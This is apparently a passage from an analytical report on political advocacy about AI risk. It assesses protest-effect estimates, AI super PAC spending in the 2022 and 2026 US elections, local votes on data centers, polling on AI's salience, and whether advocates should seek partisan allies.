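| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Reagan's shift on nuclear arms in the 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's closure of its reactors, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| The arms treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5 to 15 |

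Each figure is the difference between the probability of an outcome with protest and the probability without it. If Europe had a 40 percent chance of halting new crops without protest, Harrison's estimate means that protest raised that chance to between 70 and 90 percent. Nobody can observe the probability without protest, so every figure in the table depends on a guess about it.

He is open about how rough the estimates are. He spent two to four hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests himself. He dates the Swedish groups' letter against SCoPEx to 2022, a year too late, and his argument depends on how soon the cancellation followed the letter. The highest estimate also looks too generous, because he credits Extinction Rebellion with much of Britain's move to a net zero emissions target, but ministers had asked their advisers to study that target in October 2018, before the group's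 first mass protests. The German estimate depends on whether the Greens count as protest.

Harrison's choice of cases matters more than any single number. He looked for technologies that governments or companies had restrained and then asked whether protest had helped, so his list includes few failed campaigns. It can support his main point, that restraint is possible, but it can't show how often a new campaign should expect to succeed. He also notes a difference that favors the AI companies. DuPont could make money from substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas a company that stops building advanced models has nothing similar to sell.

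## AI risk advocates in American elections, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, some people worried about advanced AI tried to elect one of their own to Congress. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy at research centers in Oxford and Washington and later on preventing pandemics, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. His most important supporter was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Both men were associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its members consider pandemics and AI among the gravest dangers.

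Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million on Flynn, an extraordinary sum for a House primary. Its advertisements were mostly about his hard childhood in Oregon and about jobs, and had little to do with AI. Flynn's rivals asked why a billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about the seat, and some suspected Bankman-Fried wanted a friendly vote on cryptocurrency. When a super PAC close to House Democratic leaders added almost $1 million, six of Flynn's rivals protested together. One was Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who hoped to become one of the first Latinas to represent Oregon in Congress.

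Salinas won with about twice Flynn's vote. Flynn received roughly 13,000 votes, and the super PAC had spent about $800 for each one. He said he had never met Bankman-Fried, and the law barred him from coordinating with the super PAC. Oregon voters had heard too little about pandemics or AI for the result to show what they thought of either issue. They had heard a great deal from Bankman-Fried, a distant donor, and resentment of him gave them a reason to choose someone else. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

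### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Cryptocurrency companies gave technology investors a more successful model in 2024. Their super PAC, Fairshake, raised a large fund, spent heavily against candidates who wanted strict regulation, and supported allies in both parties. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future to do the same for AI, with more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. These donors want light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. They argue that regulation entrenches established companies and helps China, but they also have large stakes in companies that regulation would constrain.

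Public First, which started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, wants binding rules for the most advanced models. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*). Anthropic barred the use of that money for election campaigns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's restriction is weaker than it appears, because a group with a large budget for public education can spend the other money it raises on elections. Early in the campaign, the source of the first $3.48 million that Public First's super PACs spent was not public, according to *i built a nonpartisan tracker for ai pac spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

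Anthropic also has a commercial interest in regulation. It already tests its models and publishes its safety policies, so a law requiring both would cost it less than a competitor that did neither. Its leaders may well believe in such a law too. Public First ran its advertisements through the super PACs Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Neither name indicated that AI researchers had helped pay for the advertisements, and the names of Leading the Future's equivalents, Think Big and American Mission, were equally uninformative.

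Two more groups campaigned against the AI industry's influence. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Two Democratic strategists ran Tomorrow Together, including Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage describes their shared aim as making AI money toxic and making Democrats the party that stands up to it. These groups also had interests of their own, since teachers have jobs to protect from automation and Democratic donors want Democrats to win. All but one of the candidates they opposed in November were Republicans.

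### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The most expensive fight was in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers in New York to follow safety plans and report serious incidents. He announced his campaign for the open seat in New York's 12th district the same week that Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 1047, announced his own House bid, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in 2025.

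According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about $2 million less. The difference may come from allied groups such as Dream NYC, an ally of Public First whose donors included staff at Anthropic, the trading firm Jane Street and OpenAI, whose president was funding Leading the Future. Much of the advertising against Bores was about his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for immigration authorities, rather than his AI law.

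Bores finished second in June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million helping one supporter of regulation beat another. But such spending is meant to frighten other legislators, and they would remember that Bores had written an AI law and lost. Public First spent almost twice as much to support him, but he lost anyway, as Flynn had despite Bankman-Fried's money.

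Some advocates think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the youth group Encode, which supports the kind of law Bores wrote, told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But little-known candidates often start there, and Bores also gained $15 million worth of friendly advertising. The argument that the attacks brought helpful publicity is more convincing for AI regulation than for Bores, since the fight gave the issue attention that a state law would rarely get.

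Sledge calculated in late October that the networks, after spending heavily in contested primaries, had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the money bought in November

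Published totals for AI spending range from $50 million to $250 million because they count different things. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million, which leaves about the same AI total that Stan gives.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
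|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, spending for or against federal candidates reported by November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan, from White's tracker |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

None of these totals appears to include spending by Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and spent nearly half a billion dollars supporting Republicans. In Gage's total, the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that favor regulation or oppose AI money spent $44.4 million, over 50% more. This makes it hard to describe the election as a fight between citizens and corporate money.

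Gage also lists the main races each group entered in the general election.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans in three competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina | All lost |
| Leading the Future | Backed Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida | Won |
| Public First | Backed four Democrats | All won |
| Public First | Backed five Republicans | One won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska |
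| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-industry group | Backed three Republican Senate candidates | All lost |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it supported Darline Graham for the Senate. Press reports put its spending there at $4.8 million, and Gage found $3.2 million in federal records. Annie Andrews, the pediatrician who beat Graham, had called her "Data Center Darline". The industry's network also won many safe seats, but those victories mean little. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

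Public First's best result for its cause was the election of Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, to the House, but his San Francisco seat was safely Democratic. Ricketts, the only Republican it backed who won, also had almost $13.5 million in help from Fairshake, which attacked his opponent.

### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

With few exceptions, the Democrats in the table won and the Republicans lost. This pattern fits the results more simply than any theory about AI. Public First backed candidates of both parties for the same reason and got opposite results.

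Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance won all eleven of their contests between them, but both had opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten different targets, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine already had a 90 percent chance of losing, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time without the groups' involvement. At 80 percent, they would all lose about 13 percent of the time. The real probability was higher than either figure, because a national swing tends to defeat a party's candidates together. The groups could also choose their targets late in the year, when it was clear which Republicans were likely to lose.

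Jimmy Gomez, the tenth target, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who lost to Angela Gonzales Torres, a challenger from the left, so the Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat. She had attacked him for accepting support from Leading the Future, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Voters may have had other reasons to want a change, but his loss is the best evidence that AI money had become a liability. In Florida, by contrast, Moskowitz had Leading the Future's support and beat a Republican whom Public First had backed.

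Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute took the results as a mandate, saying in Kleinman (2026), *Statement*, that voters in conservative and liberal states had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI". Many winners did run on regulating AI. Merchant, a critic of the AI industry, cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races running advertisements against technology companies or data centers. But when so many candidates of the winning party use the same message, it will appear to have worked even if it had no effect. A fair test would compare Democrats who used it with similar Democrats who didn't.

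### The votes on data centers

Results were clearer on local ballots. On November 3, voters decided 41 measures on data centers, and the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have applied to other developments. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a summary from the election reference site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 restrictions or statements of opposition that voters approved and 13 measures in favor of data centers that they defeated.

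Of the 41 measures, five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans, some of which applied only to large facilities. Three Maine communities approved six-month moratoriums. Perry, Ohio, required developers who sought certain tax breaks to offer financial guarantees. Nine of the measures were advisory votes.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) notes that the state already has more than 200 data centers. Opponents usually get a measure onto the ballot where somebody wants to build, so these towns do not represent the whole country, but other evidence suggests that they are not very unusual. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that large majorities of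 voters nationally opposed having one in their community.

The opposition also had not yet split along party lines. The strongest evidence comes from Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who said after the election that the places that restricted data centers voted much the same way whether they leaned Democratic or Republican (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

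Local opposition to data centers is weak evidence of support for limits on dangerous AI. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes bills, pollution and a fight that Black environmental organizers had been leading for years. Building the data center in another county, or having the company pay for its own power supply, could satisfy someone with these concerns but not an AI risk advocate, because a model trained in the next county is just as dangerous. In the American Infrastructure Alliance's polling in Ohio, promises of lower bills and jobs reversed opinion, which also suggests that the opposition was not mainly about dangerous AI.

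People also had broader fears about AI, which Persily thought influenced how they saw data centers. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. When he explained that data centers run services such as Netflix, some replied that Netflix was already working fine.

Local bans could still slow the industry if enough places adopt them. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data center capacity. Moratoriums could delay the training of more powerful models, as AI risk advocates want, but they could also push construction to other states or abroad.

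### How much voters cared about AI

Both sides found a poll that supported their view. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of respondents rated AI and data centers as crucial or a major influence on how they voted. Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found after the election that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

The two results are compatible because the exit poll asked whether AI was a major factor, while Cygnal asked which issue mattered most. A voter who cared most about grocery prices but also worried that a data center might raise her electricity bill could call AI a major factor in the exit poll and still name prices to Cygnal. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, acknowledge that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than cited AI. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find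 Democrats had edge on almost all issues*, also reports that economic concerns came first.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry lobbying group, pointed out that AI and data centers rated lowest of the five issues in the exit poll, at 23 percent, apparently the share of voters who called them crucial. Merchant replied that almost a quarter of voters was a lot, and that people see technology billionaires, inequality and data centers as parts of one problem. Many voters probably do, but if they object mainly to billionaires, they may be content with a law that taxes AI companies and does nothing about catastrophic risk.

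When Cygnal asked voters in its poll which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, a more encouraging result for advocates. AI regulation seems to be in the same position as the nuclear freeze in 1984, which had wide support but seldom decided how people voted. Politicians can gain from promising regulation but may lose very little if they don't deliver it.

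### What Democrats promised

By early December the election had not led to a federal law on advanced AI, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Democrats had made many promises. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas his party would issue. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers.

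Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, made the most specific forecast. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), he doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races, but thinks the election results will determine AI policy. Congress would start from the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim expects it to pass something stronger in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and narrower limits on state laws than the House bill has. He also thinks Donald Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and the companies will soften their opposition.

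Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026). Newton recalls that Congress spent about four years from 2018 holding angry hearings on social media. The main result was a ban on TikTok that nobody enforced. Newton blames a lack of agreement about what "safe" meant, and sees the same confusion over AI, where "regulation" can mean protecting children, preserving jobs, blocking a building or preventing the creation of biological weapons. State attorneys general and juries achieved more, including a settlement of roughly $17 billion with Meta. That history gives AI risk advocates a reason to protect the states' power to act even if they get a federal law.

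### Should advocates take a side?

Public First's losses among Republicans intensified an old disagreement about partisan allies. Many AI safety groups had avoided such allies because they feared that AI would divide the parties as climate change had. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Garrison (2026) argues that this fear is misplaced once an issue is popular, because a politician who adopts a popular cause benefits without harming it. On this view, advocates should welcome Senator Bernie Sanders's support for a freeze if it draws more attention to the idea.

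Garrison argues that Trump retreated on tariffs and on his deployment of federal agents in Minneapolis after intense Democratic criticism because both policies were unpopular. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's handling of the border did not make him want looser controls. When Sanders criticized Flock, a company that sells license plate cameras, many conservatives said they disliked him but agreed with him. Garrison concludes that Trump, whose decision could be enough to stop the development of the most advanced models, will act only if the issue becomes much more salient. Garrison adds that advocates need partisan voices on both sides, since many of the largest audiences are partisan, and should fund conservative groups too.

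The argument is strongest for the next two years. Presidents do give way on unpopular policies, and a movement that refuses help from anyone affiliated with a party will reach few people. But Garrison's examples show presidents responding to public opinion, and the worry is that polarization will change public opinion itself. Environmental protection was popular in both parties in 1990, but Republican support later collapsed. Merkley and Stecula's experiment suggests that Democratic endorsements can contribute to such a fall. Immigration, one of Garrison's own examples, also counts against the argument, because Democratic voters became more favorable to it while Trump was attacking it in his first term.

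The Senate results make Republican support an immediate concern. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed Democrats with 54 seats the morning after the vote, and Hashim thought they might reach 56. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republicans, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Republicans whom Public First backed might have helped in the House, but most of them lost.

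Advocates can use partisan messengers without opposing only one party's candidates. Guardrails Alliance opposed a Democrat who had accepted the industry's support, so politicians in both parties had reason to think it might oppose them too. Tomorrow Together opposed only Republicans, which gives a Republican senator no incentive to vote for an AI safety bill if he expects the group to oppose him anyway.
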